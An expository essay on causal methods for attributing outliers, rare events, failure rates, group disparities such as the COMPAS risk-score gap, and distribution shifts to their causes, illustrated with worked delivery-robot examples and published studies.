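Investigations of technical systems often begin with an unusual measurement, such as a delivery that arrives 90 minutes late. Late deliveries usually come with other unusual measurements, and many of these are only consequences of something earlier. In 2022 Kailash Budhathoki and colleagues, in *Causal Structure-Based Root Cause Analysis of Outliers*, proposed looking for the variable whose own background factor was unusual. They measure how extreme a value is by

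outlier score = −log P(a value at least this extreme)

A one-in-a-thousand delay scores 3 with base-10 logarithms. The method replaces a variable's background factor with new random draws and calculates how much less likely the extreme value becomes.

Suppose loading takes an extra 60 minutes in 1% of deliveries and traffic adds 30 minutes in 10%. The two are independent, and nothing else causes delays. A 90-minute delay requires both, so its probability is 1 in 1,000, which is 3 points if each factor of ten counts as one. If we keep the loading problem and redraw the traffic, the probability rises to 1 in 10. Loading therefore accounts for 2 of the 3 points and traffic for 1. The robot also departed an hour late, but only because of the loading, so the departure time gets no points of its own. The order of the steps makes no difference in this example, but when it does, the method uses Shapley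 values.

Some outliers have no single cause. Haghighat and Janzing (2026), in *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, consider a total that is the sum of many independent, similar parts. If the parts follow a bell curve, an extreme total usually means that all of them were high at once, whereas if single parts are occasionally enormous, one of them is usually responsible. This applies to the most extreme of many ordinary cases. When something in the system has broken, it makes more sense to look for one change.

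Haghighat and Janzing grade causes with a score that does not require this delivery's background factors. They take it from *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM*, which Oesterle, Blöbaum and colleagues published in 2025:

explanation score = 1 − log P(Y=y | do(X=x)) / log P(Y=y)

The score is 1 if the cause makes the event certain, 0 if it leaves the event's probability unchanged, and negative if it makes the event less likely. A cause that raises the probability from one in a million to one in a thousand scores 1/2, because it covers half the distance to certainty on a logarithmic scale.

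The logarithm favours rare causes. Suppose a failure requires a one-in-a-billion fault and a condition that holds one time in ten. The methods grade them very differently:

| | Rare fault | Common condition |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 |
| Share of the possible rise in probability | 0.1 | almost 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Explanation score | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Haghighat and Janzing prefer the last row because they think a much rarer factor deserves much more attention. They add that recording the common condition as two separate conditions changes the fault's Shapley value, even though the failure is the same.

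People usually explain a rare event with a story in which one thing led to another. To grade a whole story, Haghighat and Janzing replace the probability of the final event, in the numerator of the score, with the probability that every event in the story happens once its root causes have happened. Their example is a chain of four events, each of which can happen only after the one before:

| Event | Probability, given the event before | Contribution to the score |
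|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 3/8 |
| 2 | certain | 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3/8 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 | 2/8 |

The final event has a probability of 1 in 100 million. If events 1 and 3 are the root causes, all that remains is the 1-in-100 step from event 3 to event 4, so the score is

1 − log(1/100) / log(1/100,000,000) = 1 − 2/8 = 3/4

Adding event 4 to the root causes would raise the score to 1, but the final event would then be part of its own explanation. Root causes can come anywhere in a chain. Event 3 is a root cause because it was very unlikely even after event 2, while event 2 is not, because it was bound to follow event 1. The contributions add up, so averaging over orderings is unnecessary.

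The same calculation can reveal a weak step in a story. Haghighat and Janzing asked the language model Claude Opus 4.5 to explain how an imaginary American became homeless long term. Its story went from untreated schizophrenia to lost jobs, eviction, a lack of family support and homelessness. In separate conversations, they asked the same model how likely each step was, given the one before. Its answers were 55%, 80%, 5% and 20%, and it put the overall probability of long-term homelessness at 0.05%. With schizophrenia as the root cause, the story scores only 0.29. The 5% step is the weakest because the man's illness, not his eviction, explains why his family cut him off. The story therefore needs a direct link from the illness to the loss of support.

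The researchers chose this example because it was instructive, and the model itself estimated every probability in it. They warn that even a high score would not show that the story was true.

### Does one event need a counterfactual?

The explanation score uses interventions but not counterfactuals. That is a surprising choice for explaining single events, and Haghighat and Janzing defend it with an example:

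Y ← X and N

where N is much rarer than X. Suppose, for instance, that one delivery in a hundred takes a shortcut through a park, and that once in a million deliveries a branch falls there at just the wrong moment. A robot takes the shortcut and the branch crushes it. Without the shortcut, this robot would certainly have survived. But in all but one in a million deliveries, taking the shortcut makes no difference. The accident has a probability of 1 in 100 million, and the explanation scores are

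shortcut: 1 − log(1/1,000,000) / log(1/100,000,000) = 1 − 6/8 = 1/4

branch: 1 − log(1/100) / log(1/100,000,000) = 1 − 2/8 = 3/4

Haghighat and Janzing accept that counterfactuals can matter for understanding a single event. But they want explanations that other people can easily test and that hold for a substantial share of cases, and "the shortcut destroyed the robot" meets neither standard well.

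However, a low score does not mean that the cause was unnecessary. If nothing confounds the cause and the outcome, and the cause raises the outcome's probability, then

probability of necessity ≥ 1 − P(Y=1)^score

This follows from the lower limit in the previous section, 1 − 1/RR. The outcome is no more likely without the cause than it is overall, so the limit is at least 1 − P(Y=1)/P(Y=1 | do(X=1)), and by the definition of the score that ratio equals P(Y=1)^score. Haghighat and Janzing state the result for monotonic causes, but as a lower limit it does not require that the cause never prevents the outcome. For the shortcut, it gives

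1 − (1/100,000,000)^(1/4) = 0.99

So a score of only 1/4 means the shortcut was almost certainly necessary. Because the accident is so rare, any other cause that could have crushed the robot must be rare too, and is unlikely to have been present on the same occasion. For less rare events, the lower limit on the probability of necessity is lower. If an event happens once in about 148 cases, a score of 1/5 means this probability is at least 0.63.

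Under both approaches, the shortcut was therefore necessary for the loss of the robot, but that fact matters more under one than the other. An insurer deciding whether the shortcut caused the loss needs the counterfactual. A manager considering banning the shortcut also needs to know that it is harmless 999,999 times in a million.

Interventional and counterfactual measures conflict more seriously when a cause harms some cases and helps others. Lee and colleagues give an example like that of the two clinics, in which an investor buys a stock and makes a profit. In one model, the investor profits only if the choice of whether to buy matches an unpredictable market. In the other, the choice makes no difference. Any measure based on interventions gives the choice a score of 0 in both models. Its counterfactual Shapley value is 1/2 in the first model and 0 in the second.

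The conflict remains even when the event is rare. Suppose one route in a thousand has loose gravel, and a different one in a thousand has high kerbs. The new navigation software fails only on the gravel, and the old software fails only at the kerbs. A robot with the new software fails on gravel. Both versions fail equally often, so the new software has an explanation score of 0, and the lower limit on its probability of necessity is also 0. But the old software would have crossed the gravel, so the true probability of necessity is 1. An investigator would have to look at what was on the route to find that out.

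## Attributing a standing pattern to a cause

One crushed robot may be bad luck, but if a quarter of a company's deliveries fail month after month, someone will ask why so many do. In *Why Ask Why?* (2013), Andrew Gelman and Guido Imbens call this a reverse causal question, because we start from an effect and look for its causes. With a forward causal question, we start from a cause, such as new software, and look for its effects. Reverse questions have no single right answer, since every failure has many causes, including the hills, the batteries, the software and the decision to use robots at all.

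Gelman and Imbens argue that such questions are still worth asking because they prompt hypotheses. People usually ask them when something doesn't match their expectations. If the company expected 10% of deliveries to fail and 25% do, the investigator looks for a variable the company hasn't accounted for. Each candidate then leads to a forward question. For example, a trial can show how many deliveries would fail with the old software, or with fresh batteries.

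### How much of a failure rate a cause explains

One can also calculate an attributable fraction for a whole population, including the cases that were not exposed to the cause:

attributable fraction = (rate now − rate without the cause) / rate now

Suppose half the robots run the old version of the software and half run the new one. At the trial's failure rates, 25% of all deliveries fail. If every robot ran the old version, 20% would fail. The attributable fraction is (25 − 20)/25, or 20%.

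It depends on how common the cause is, even when the average effect stays at 10 points:

| Robots with the new software | Deliveries that fail | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 5% |
| 50% | 25% | 20% |
| 100% | 30% | 33% |

Like the fraction among the exposed, this is a net figure, so it does not show how many failures the new software prevents.

Attributable fractions for different causes need not add up to 100%. Suppose again that 10% of robots have a dirty camera and 50% have an outdated map, independently of each other:

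| | Failure requires both faults | Either fault is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate now | 5% | 55% |
| Failure rate with every camera clean | 0% | 50% |
| Failure rate with every map up to date | 0% | 10% |
| Attributable fraction, dirty cameras | 100% | 9% |
| Attributable fraction, outdated maps | 100% | 82% |
| Sum | 200% | 91% |

In the first column, removing either fault prevents every failure, so each fraction is 100%. In the second, 5 of every 55 failures involve both faults. A company would have to fix both to prevent those, so they count towards neither fraction. Therefore, even if software accounts for 60% of failures, other causes may account for more than 40%.

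Shapley values would make the shares add up to 100%, giving each fault in the first column half. A manager who relied on these shares would expect cleaning every camera to halve the failures, when it would eliminate them. Choosing a repair therefore requires the attributable fraction.

### Splitting a gap between groups

Many patterns are differences between groups, and the size of a difference is little evidence of its cause. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) illustrates this with two invented models of admissions to the University of California, Berkeley. In the first, 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science departments, which admit 80% of applicants. The rest apply to arts and humanities departments, which admit 10%. No department considers sex. In the second, every department admits 24% of men and 10% of women. Men's overall admission rate is 14 percentage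 points higher in both models, but the university discriminates directly only in the second. Comparing men's and women's admission rates within each department would show which model was right.

In *Fairness in Decision-Making*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2018) split such a gap into three parts. The direct part comes from the decision-maker's use of group membership itself. The indirect part runs through intermediate variables that membership affects, such as the choice of department. The confounded part, which they call spurious, comes from variables that differ between the groups for other reasons.

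Suppose a court's risk score flags 10% of people to begin with. Belonging to group B adds 5 points to a person's chance of a flag, a previous conviction adds 30, and being young adds 20. The chance of having a conviction is 20%, plus 10 points in group B, perhaps because police patrol its streets more, and plus 20 points for the young. In group A, 40% are young, compared with 60% in group B. One can get from group A's rate to group B's in three steps:

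| | Flagged | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| Group A as it is | 26.4% | |
| The score treats them as members of group B | 31.4% | 5.0 (direct) |
| They also have the convictions they would have had in group B | 34.4% | 3.0 (indirect) |
| Group B as it is, with more young people | 39.6% | 5.2 (confounded) |

In symbols, let X be 0 for group A and 1 for group B, and let Y be 1 for a flag. Y₀ and Y₁ are the potential outcomes, as before. Y(1, W₀) is the outcome if the score treated someone as a member of group B while the intermediate variables W kept the values they would have in group A. Then

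direct part = P(Y(1, W₀)=1 | X=0) − P(Y₀=1 | X=0)

indirect part = P(Y₁=1 | X=0) − P(Y(1, W₀)=1 | X=0)

confounded part = P(Y₁=1 | X=1) − P(Y₁=1 | X=0)

Adding the three parts cancels the middle terms and leaves the gap, P(Y=1 | X=1) − P(Y=1 | X=0). Zhang and Bareinboim define the last two parts in the opposite direction and subtract them, which gives the same total.

If the model includes every common cause of these variables, ordinary records are enough to estimate all three parts. For the direct part, one compares members of the two groups who have the same age and record, and averages the differences using group A's mix of ages and records:

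direct part = Σ [P(Y=1 | X=1, w, z) − P(Y=1 | X=0, w, z)] × P(w | X=0, z) × P(z | X=0)

The sum runs over all records w and ages z. If there may be hidden common causes, the data may give only a range of values for a part. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) works with such ranges.

The size of each part can depend on the order of the steps. Suppose a score flags only members of group B who have a conviction, and that 20% of group A and 30% of group B have one. The gap in flag rates is 30 points. If we first change the score to treat group A as it treats group B, the direct part is 20 points and the indirect part is 10. If we first change group A's conviction rate to match group B's, the gap stays the same because the score never flags group A, so the indirect part is 0 and the direct part is 30. Plečko and Bareinboim average the two orders, as a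 Shapley value does, which gives a direct part of 25 and an indirect part of 5.

They also show that parts can cancel. In one example, women do better than men of the same age on an accountancy test, but the women who apply are younger, and younger applicants do worse. Each effect changes the hiring rate by 14 percentage points, so men and women get jobs at the same rate. Effects can also cancel within the direct part. At another company, young women are 20 percentage points less likely to be hired than young men, and older men are 20 percentage points less likely to be hired than older women. With equal numbers of young and older applicants, the average direct effect is zero, although the company uses sex in every decision.

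### The COMPAS risk score

COMPAS is a risk assessment tool made by the company Northpointe. Courts in Broward County, Florida, have used it to predict whether people will reoffend within two years. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, split the gap between white and non-white people, both in the tool's predictions and in recorded reoffending. Positive figures mean a higher rate for non-white people, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals:

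| | Predicted to reoffend | Reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6.0 ± 3.0 | −0.1 ± 2.6 |
| Indirect, through earlier offences and the current charge | 7.7 ± 1.5 | 5.1 ± 1.2 |
| Confounded, through age and sex | 3.8 ± 1.6 | 3.2 ± 1.5 |
| Sum | about 17.5 | about 8 |

The predicted gap is about twice the recorded one, and the direct part accounts for roughly two thirds of the excess. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) attributes about 85% of a similar measure of confounding in these data to age and the rest to sex.

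The figures do not determine which parts are unfair. American law lets an employer or an agency use some variables that differ between groups if it has a good enough reason, known as business necessity. Plečko and Bareinboim propose that each part should be zero if the law forbids its route, and as large in the predictions as in reality if the law permits it. If a court permitted the use of only age and sex, as in their hypothetical example, COMPAS would fail on the direct and indirect parts but pass on the confounded part, because 3.8 and 3.2 are statistically indistinguishable.

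This test also clarifies an old dispute over whether a fair tool should satisfy statistical parity or predictive parity. Statistical parity requires the same rate of adverse predictions in each group, while predictive parity requires a given score to correspond to the same risk in each group. A tool cannot satisfy both unless the groups reoffend at the same rate. On Plečko and Bareinboim's account, the dispute is about which routes to permit, because someone who permits no route is asking for statistical parity and someone who permits every route is asking for predictive parity.

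The word "direct" needs care because it covers every route that does not pass through a variable in the model. ProPublica, the news organisation that published the data in 2016, reported that the COMPAS questionnaire does not ask about race. The 6 points therefore probably reflect other answers, which the model leaves out. If the model included those answers, some or all of the direct part might become indirect. The same caution applies to *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026), which analyses a standard dataset on American incomes. In that dataset, women are about 19 points more likely than men to have a low income, and the paper classes about 16 of those points as direct.

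### What it means to change someone's race

The formulas refer to what would have happened to white people if they had not been white. Plečko and Bareinboim acknowledge that nobody intends to change a person's race, but argue that a structural causal model gives the counterfactual a definite meaning.

Critics doubt that anyone can write the right model. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) imagine that a lender refuses a loan to Nora, who is Latina and earns $40,000. "If Nora had earned $60,000, she would have got the loan" describes a clear change, but "If Nora had not been Latina, she would have got the loan" requires us to imagine a Nora who differs only in that respect. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that social categories often cannot be varied in this way, and that supposing they can may require an incoherent theory of what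 race is. They also cite the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, who argues that the counterfactual model of causation is the wrong way to detect discrimination, whether in law or in social science.

The force of the objection depends on what one proposes to change:

| What changes | Can anyone do it? | Part of the gap it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| The entry for race in a file | Yes, by editing the file and rerunning the model | Direct |
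| What an official believes about a person's race | Yes, with otherwise identical applications | Direct |
| A person's race from birth, with all that follows from it | No | Direct and indirect |

The objection has little force against the first two kinds of change, but these are limited because a lender that never sees race can still refuse everyone in certain postcodes. Estimating the indirect part of the COMPAS gap requires the third kind, since it depends on how many earlier offences a white person would have had on record if they had lived their whole life as someone who was not white.

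Someone who rejects these counterfactuals can still use the estimates, because they are calculated only from ordinary rates. The direct part then means that COMPAS gave adverse predictions to non-white people about 6 percentage points more often than to white people of the same age and sex with similar records. That difference is worth investigating even if one doesn't accept race as its cause.

Even if we accept the counterfactuals, we cannot infer from the gap between groups how any one person was affected. Plečko and Bareinboim give two models of salaries at a start-up that produce the same data and have the same causal diagram. In both, sex raises the average salary by one unit directly and lowers it by one unit through an intermediate variable. In one model, no individual's salary would change if their sex were different, while in the other almost everyone's would, with the increases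 and decreases cancelling out.

### Variation with causes that affect each other

An investigator may also want to know why outcomes vary from one delivery or one income to the next. This variation is harder to explain when the causes affect each other. Suppose someone uploads an exact copy of a popular video. Because the two videos are always identical, a method that uses only the data might give each half the credit. Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, want to give all the credit to the original.

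Their measure comes from the study of twins. Imagine giving someone a twin who has the same environment but a fresh random draw of genes. The more the twins differ in height, the more of the variation in height is due to genes. For any cause,

counterfactual explainability = Var(Y − Y′) / (2 × Var(Y))

Here Var is the variance, and Y′ is what the outcome would have been in the same case if the cause's own background factors had been redrawn and all other background factors kept the same. The result is 0 if redrawing never changes the outcome and 1 if Y′ resembles Y no more than the outcome of an unrelated case does. The copied video has no background factors of its own, so its explainability is 0.

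For the fleet with half the robots on each version, 2 × Var(Y) is 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375. Drawing the software again switches the version half the time, and the switch changes the outcome only for deliveries that the new software harms or helps:

| | Fleet A | Fleet B | Fleet C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed or helped | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Outcome changes after a new draw | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Explainability of the software | 13% | 40% | 67% |

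The attributable fraction is 20% in all three fleets. Explainability differs between the fleets because it counts prevented failures as well as added ones, so a trial cannot determine it. Gao and Zhao get a single answer by assuming that cases keep their rank. For example, a person who would have one of the highest incomes with one level of education would also have one of the highest with any other. For the fleets, this assumption is equivalent to monotonicity, which only fleet A satisfies.

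The answer also depends on which causes affect which. Take the light that is on when two switches are in the same position. If people set each switch by a separate coin flip, a new flip for either one changes the light half the time, so each switch has an explainability of 100%. As with attributable fractions, the figures add up to more than 100% because the switches work together. If a coin flip instead decides whether the second switch copies the first or does the opposite, the switches and the light follow the same pattern as before, but the first switch no longer makes any difference to the light. Its explainability is 0%, and the second switch's is still 100%.

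Gao and Zhao applied the measure to the incomes of American-born adults aged 25 and over in 1994 and 2018. They assumed that sex and race can affect education and that all three can affect income. Depending on the age group, education explained between 5% and 16% of the variation in the logarithm of income, sex explained between 1% and 9%, and race explained little or nothing. Between a third and a half of the variation explained by sex came from its interaction with education, which suggests that education affected men's and women's incomes differently. Sex explained less in 2018 than in 1994, and less among people in their late twenties than among older people.

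These percentages are less reliable than they look, because two other ways of estimating them gave considerably different results. The percentage for race can also be low even when the earnings gap is large, because a group that makes up 1% of the population contributes little to the total variation even if its members earn far less than everyone else.

### Why failure reports are not enough

Investigators often have records only of what went wrong. Suppose the company collects 250 failure reports, and 150 of them, or 60%, come from robots with the new software. Whether this counts against the new software depends on deliveries that nobody reported:

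| Deliveries with new software | Deliveries with old software | New software fails | Old software fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 30% | 20% |
| 750 | 500 | 20% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 250 | 15% | 40% |

The 250 reports are the same in every row. A fault that appears in every report may be just as common among successful deliveries. Catalogues of language-model agents' failures have this problem too, and the choice of benchmark can distort them further.

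Failure reports can also make unrelated causes look related. Suppose either a dirty camera or an outdated map is enough to stop a robot, and half of the fleet has outdated maps, whether or not their cameras are clean. Among the robots that failed, all those with clean cameras have outdated maps, since nothing else could have stopped them, but only half of those with dirty cameras do. An engineer who read only the failure reports might wrongly conclude that having a dirty camera makes a robot less likely to have an outdated map.

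So failure reports are a good source of hypotheses, but testing one also requires successes, though a sample of them is enough. Suppose the company used each version for 500 deliveries, and an engineer checks 75 successful ones at random. About 35 will have used the new software and 40 the old. The ratio of new to old is 150/100, or 1.5, among the failures and 35/40, or 0.875, among the successes. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.7, which shows that failure is more common with the new software. The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when failures are rare, but here a quarter of deliveries fail, so it overstates the true risk ratio of 1.5.

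## Attributing a change in behaviour to the part that changed

Suppose 18% of a company's deliveries failed in March and 30% in April. Between the two months, the company updated its robots' software and took on more difficult routes. How much of the 12-percentage-point increase came from the routes, and how much from the software update?

*Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) answers this kind of pattern question by treating the two periods as two versions of one causal model. Each variable has the same causes in both versions, but some of the mechanisms differ. One can then calculate what would have happened if only some of those mechanisms had changed.

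### Swapping mechanisms one at a time

The method starts from a causal graph, which has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The graph splits the probability of any combination of values into one factor per mechanism:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | its direct causes) × … × P(xₙ | its direct causes)

A variable with no causes in the graph simply has its own distribution. The company's graph has one arrow, from route to failure, so the two factors are P(route) and P(failure | route):

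| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Share of routes that are hard | 20% | 40% |
| Failure rate on hard routes | 50% | 60% |
| Failure rate on easy routes | 10% | 10% |

Each mechanism can take its March or its April form, which gives four failure rates:

| | March's system | April's system |
|---|---|---|
| March's routes | 18% | 20% |
| April's routes | 26% | 30% |

The 18% and the 30% are observed failure rates. The other two are hypothetical, each combining one month's system with the other month's routes. For example, March's system on April's routes would fail in 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26% of deliveries.

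If we swap the routes first, they add 8 points and the system then adds 4. If we swap the system first, it adds 2 points and the routes then add 10. The answers differ because the company sent more robots to the routes where the system had become worse, so the two changes reinforce each other. Budhathoki and colleagues consider any single order arbitrary, so they average the two with Shapley values, which gives the routes 9 points and the system 3. The same procedure works for a median or a variance, and a mechanism's share is negative if its change prevented failures.

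*A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (Zhou, Janzing and colleagues, 2026) argues against the averaging, although it shares two authors with the 2021 paper. It studies online shops, where a product's price affects how many units people buy. Because price comes first in the causal order, the method swaps it first instead of averaging. This rule would give the routes 8 points and the system 4. In the paper's simulations, it came closer to the true contributions than the Shapley values did, but the paper defined those contributions by the same causal order.

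The order in which mechanisms changed also need not match the order in which causes act. The company could have run April's software on March's routes. If its records show that the routes changed on 1 April and the software on 15 April, it has good reason to attribute 8 points to the routes, because the failure rate was actually 26% between the two changes, before it rose to 30%.

A manager choosing a repair can compare the effects of the repairs directly, without either set of shares. Going back to March's system while keeping April's routes would lower the failure rate from 30% to 26%, a reduction of 4 points. Going back to March's routes while keeping April's system would lower it to 20%, a reduction of 10 points. Like attributable fractions, these reductions can add up to more than the total change, as they do here, where they add up to 14 points and the total change is 12.

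### Has the mechanism changed at all?

Two samples from an unchanged mechanism will almost always differ a little, and a method that treats the difference as real will attribute part of the change in behaviour to that mechanism. Suppose the company made only 100 deliveries a month, with 20 on hard routes in March and 40 in April. Chance alone would produce a gap of 10 percentage points or more between the two months' failure rates on hard routes about half the time.

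Budhathoki and colleagues therefore first test each mechanism by checking whether knowing the period still helps to predict a variable once its direct causes are known. If it does not, they estimate the mechanism from both samples together and give it a share of zero.

One application of the method, to 30,718 Americans in a 1994 census dataset, compared men with women instead of one period with another. In the graph used, education affects occupation, and both affect income. Nearly all of the difference in how many men and women earned over $50,000 came from the mechanism for occupation, meaning that men and women with the same education had different jobs. The result doesn't explain why their jobs differed, because this mechanism contains everything the graph leaves out, including field of study, caring for relatives and discrimination in hiring.

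DoWhy-GCM, an open-source Python library that Patrick Blöbaum and colleagues described in 2024, can do these calculations when given a graph and data. The calculations are harder on large graphs, however. Zhou and colleagues report that the 2021 method takes minutes on 34 variables with a year of daily data, and more than ten minutes with confidence intervals. They found its month-to-month comparisons, with about 30 daily observations in each month, too unstable to use. Their own method took 1.6 seconds on a system of more than 130 measures. It gets most of the structure from arithmetic relationships, such as revenue equalling price times units sold, and fits statistical models only for the few causal links they add.

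### Why a model's accuracy drops

A machine-learning model often makes more mistakes after deployment, even though its weights stay the same. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) adapts the swapping method to this problem by measuring the model's average error instead of a failure rate. Many changes in the data don't affect a given model's accuracy, and some improve it, so the size of a change is a poor guide to how much of the added error it caused.

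Nobody has data from the hybrid worlds, such as April's routes with March's system. Zhang and colleagues approximate them by reweighting the observed cases. In the delivery example, hard routes make up 40% of deliveries in April and 20% in March, so each March delivery on a hard route counts 0.4/0.2 = 2 times, and each one on an easy route counts 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 times. The weighted failure rate is 26%, as before. When there are many variables, Zhang and colleagues get the weights by training a classifier to tell the two periods apart.

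Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, used this approach on models that mark multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans. They had scans of 53 patients from four centres, with outlines of the lesions by seven experts. They measured how well a model's outline overlapped with an expert's, on a scale from 0 to 100, and divided the drop between two mechanisms:

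| | Share of how experts mark lesions | Share of how centres make scans |
|---|---|---|
| Tested against a different expert | 7.4 ± 8.9 | 1.6 ± 7.1 |
| Tested at a different centre | 2.6 ± 5.8 | 6.5 ± 9.1 |

On average, the method attributed the larger share to whatever the researchers had changed, as a sound method should. But the spreads exceed the averages, so the result for a particular hospital may be far from the average. The first row also shows that measured accuracy can drop because the reference used to judge it has changed. A model that draws the same outline as before will score lower if the new expert draws lesions differently.

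These calculations require correct answers from both periods, which may arrive late. A bank may wait months to learn whether a borrower defaults. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's current accuracy before the answers come in. Its running example is a music service that predicts which customers will cancel. If the data begin to show less listening, customers may really be listening less, in which case more of them will cancel. Or a fault in the data pipeline may have replaced some customers' listening records with zeros, in which case those customers are no more likely to cancel than before.

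The two standard methods each assume one of these causes. Reweighting assumes that the customers changed, while optimal transport, which matches new records to similar old ones and borrows their answers, assumes that only the recording changed. Leest and colleagues compared their errors in estimating F1, an accuracy score between 0 and 1:

| What really changed | Assuming no drop | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
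|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both the population and the data pipeline changed, assuming no drop in performance was more accurate than using either reweighting or optimal transport. Leest and colleagues instead reproduce the known pipeline faults in old data with known answers, then reweight those data using only variables the faults did not affect. They tested this combined method on 15 datasets with real differences between populations and simulated faults. When data were missing in the music example, their estimates of the share of correct predictions were off by 3.0 percentage points on average, compared with 4.9 for reweighting and 6.3 for optimal transport. The combined method usually had the lowest error, though not for every dataset and measure.

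They also estimate how much each repair would gain under current conditions, which corresponds to the manager's figure of 4 points in the delivery example. In a simulated twelve-week deployment with five faults, one fault wiped out many customers' profiles but hardly affected the predictions, while a changed code for payment methods harmed them more. In the last week, refreshing out-of-date listening records would have lowered F1. The method missed a sharp drop in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled for unknown reasons. In the main tests, the researchers also gave the method information about which faults had occurred, which engineers often lack.

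Explaining only why a model's average prediction changed requires neither correct answers nor a causal graph. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) does this with a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. It replaces the old proportion of yes answers with the new one, one question at a time, and averages each replacement's effect over the different orders. One tree predicted house prices that were on average $60,400 higher in high-income areas than in low-income ones. More than half of this difference arose because a larger share of houses in high-income areas had over six rooms and a smaller share of those houses had more than one bedroom.

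For a model made of many trees, the method uses the tree that leaves the least of the change unexplained. In a model of 100 trees that predicted breast cancer, the predicted rate of malignancy was 25.3 points lower in later cases than in those from January 1989. The best tree left 0.4% of this drop unexplained, and another left 31.2%. A low figure means that changes in the proportion of cases in each of the tree's groups account for the change in the predictions. It doesn't explain why those proportions changed, and a different tree might attribute the same change to other groups.

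### One day, one person

So far, the outcome has been an average over many cases. In *The Counterfactual-Shapley Value*, Sharma, Li and Jiao (2022) instead explained single days in a search-advertising system when the average number of ads matching a search was unusually high or low. For each of about 250 categories of search, they predicted the number of matching ads from the volume of searches, the supply of ads and the recent past. They treated the gap between the predicted and actual numbers as that day's background factor. Keeping this factor fixed, they set searches and ads back to their values a week earlier, one at a time, and averaged each one's effect over the possible orders.

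On 26 November 2021, the day after Thanksgiving, the average was 18.3% higher than a week before. Changes in searches accounted for 13.5 points and changes in the supply of ads for 4.8. People had searched less about health, law and business, which few ads match, so the average over the remaining searches rose. On 4 December, a surge of searches in the hobbies category lowered the average by 1.7%. More than 70% of the extra searches were about cheetahs, because it was International Cheetah Day.

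Nobody knows the true shares for these days, so Sharma and colleagues also ran simulations in which they changed two categories and knew which mattered more. Their method picked the right one almost every time when the supply of ads had changed, and 70–80% of the time when the volume of searches had changed. Shapley methods without the day's background factors did no better than guessing. That comparison overstates the value of the background factors, because those methods also used a cruder model that predicted the overall average directly.

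The same question arises when one person's credit score changes. Take the loan applicant from earlier, who had an income of 30 and a debt of 10 at a bank that scored income minus twice debt. A year later, the income is 36 and the debt is 8, but the bank now subtracts three times the debt:

| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's finances | 10 | 0 |
| This year's finances | 20 | 12 |

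The score has risen by only 2 points. Averaged over the two orders in which the changes can be applied, the applicant's better finances added 11 points and the bank's stricter rule took away 9. Under the old rule, the applicant would now have the 20 points needed for a loan.

Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing (2022) proposed this calculation in *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes*. It is exact for a scoring formula because the bank can run both versions on both sets of data. They mainly applied it to people's earnings, for which no such formula exists, so they fitted one regression to the earnings of 595 heads of American households in a 1976 survey and another to those of the same people in 1982. Overall, about 76% of the growth in earnings came from the change in the regression and 24% from changes in the people, chiefly their extra work experience. For the person whose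 earnings grew most, changes in weeks worked and experience mattered more than the change in the regression.

But that person's earnings rose about eightfold, and the calculation can divide only the part of the rise that the regressions predict. It leaves out background factors, which might include a promotion or a recovery from illness. Including them requires a structural causal model and the person's own background factors at both dates. The paper's appendix describes how to swap these too, provided that what we observe determines each background factor exactly, as it did for the braking car. This condition generally isn't met when outcomes are yes-or-no.

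For this reason, we can infer little about any one delivery from the 9 and 3 points. If a robot failed on a hard route in April, the probability that March's system would have succeeded there could be anything from 1/6 to 5/6, even if hard routes were alike in both months.

### When the assumptions fail

Attributing a change requires a correct causal graph, but several graphs may fit the same data. Suppose a model diagnoses flu in everyone who coughs. Of the patients with flu, 60% cough, compared with 10% of the rest. When the share of patients with flu rises from 10% to 30%, the model's error rate rises from 13% to 19%. If flu causes coughing, only one mechanism has changed, and all 6 points are attributed to the spread of flu. If the graph instead has coughing causing flu, 3.4 points are attributed to more coughing and 2.6 to a change in how often patients with and without a cough have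 flu. Zhang and colleagues make the same point with a linear model, and add that the direction of an arrow generally cannot be determined from data without experiments.

Leaving out a variable can also lead an analyst to attribute a change to the wrong variable. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) gives an example in which people's activity changes because more of the users are young, although users of any given age behave as they did before. An analyst who did not record age would attribute the change to activity itself rather than to the age distribution.

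The damage is greater if the missing variable affects both a cause and its effect. Suppose the software update made no difference, and that it never rained in March but rained during a third of April's deliveries:

| | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of routes that are hard | 20% | 80% |
| Failure rate on hard routes | 50% | 65% |
| Failure rate on easy routes | 10% | 10% |

These figures produce the same failure rates that we began with. In April, 40% of routes are hard and 60% of deliveries on them fail. The method still attributes 9 points to the routes and 3 to the system if it leaves out the weather, but it attributes all 12 to the weather if it includes it.

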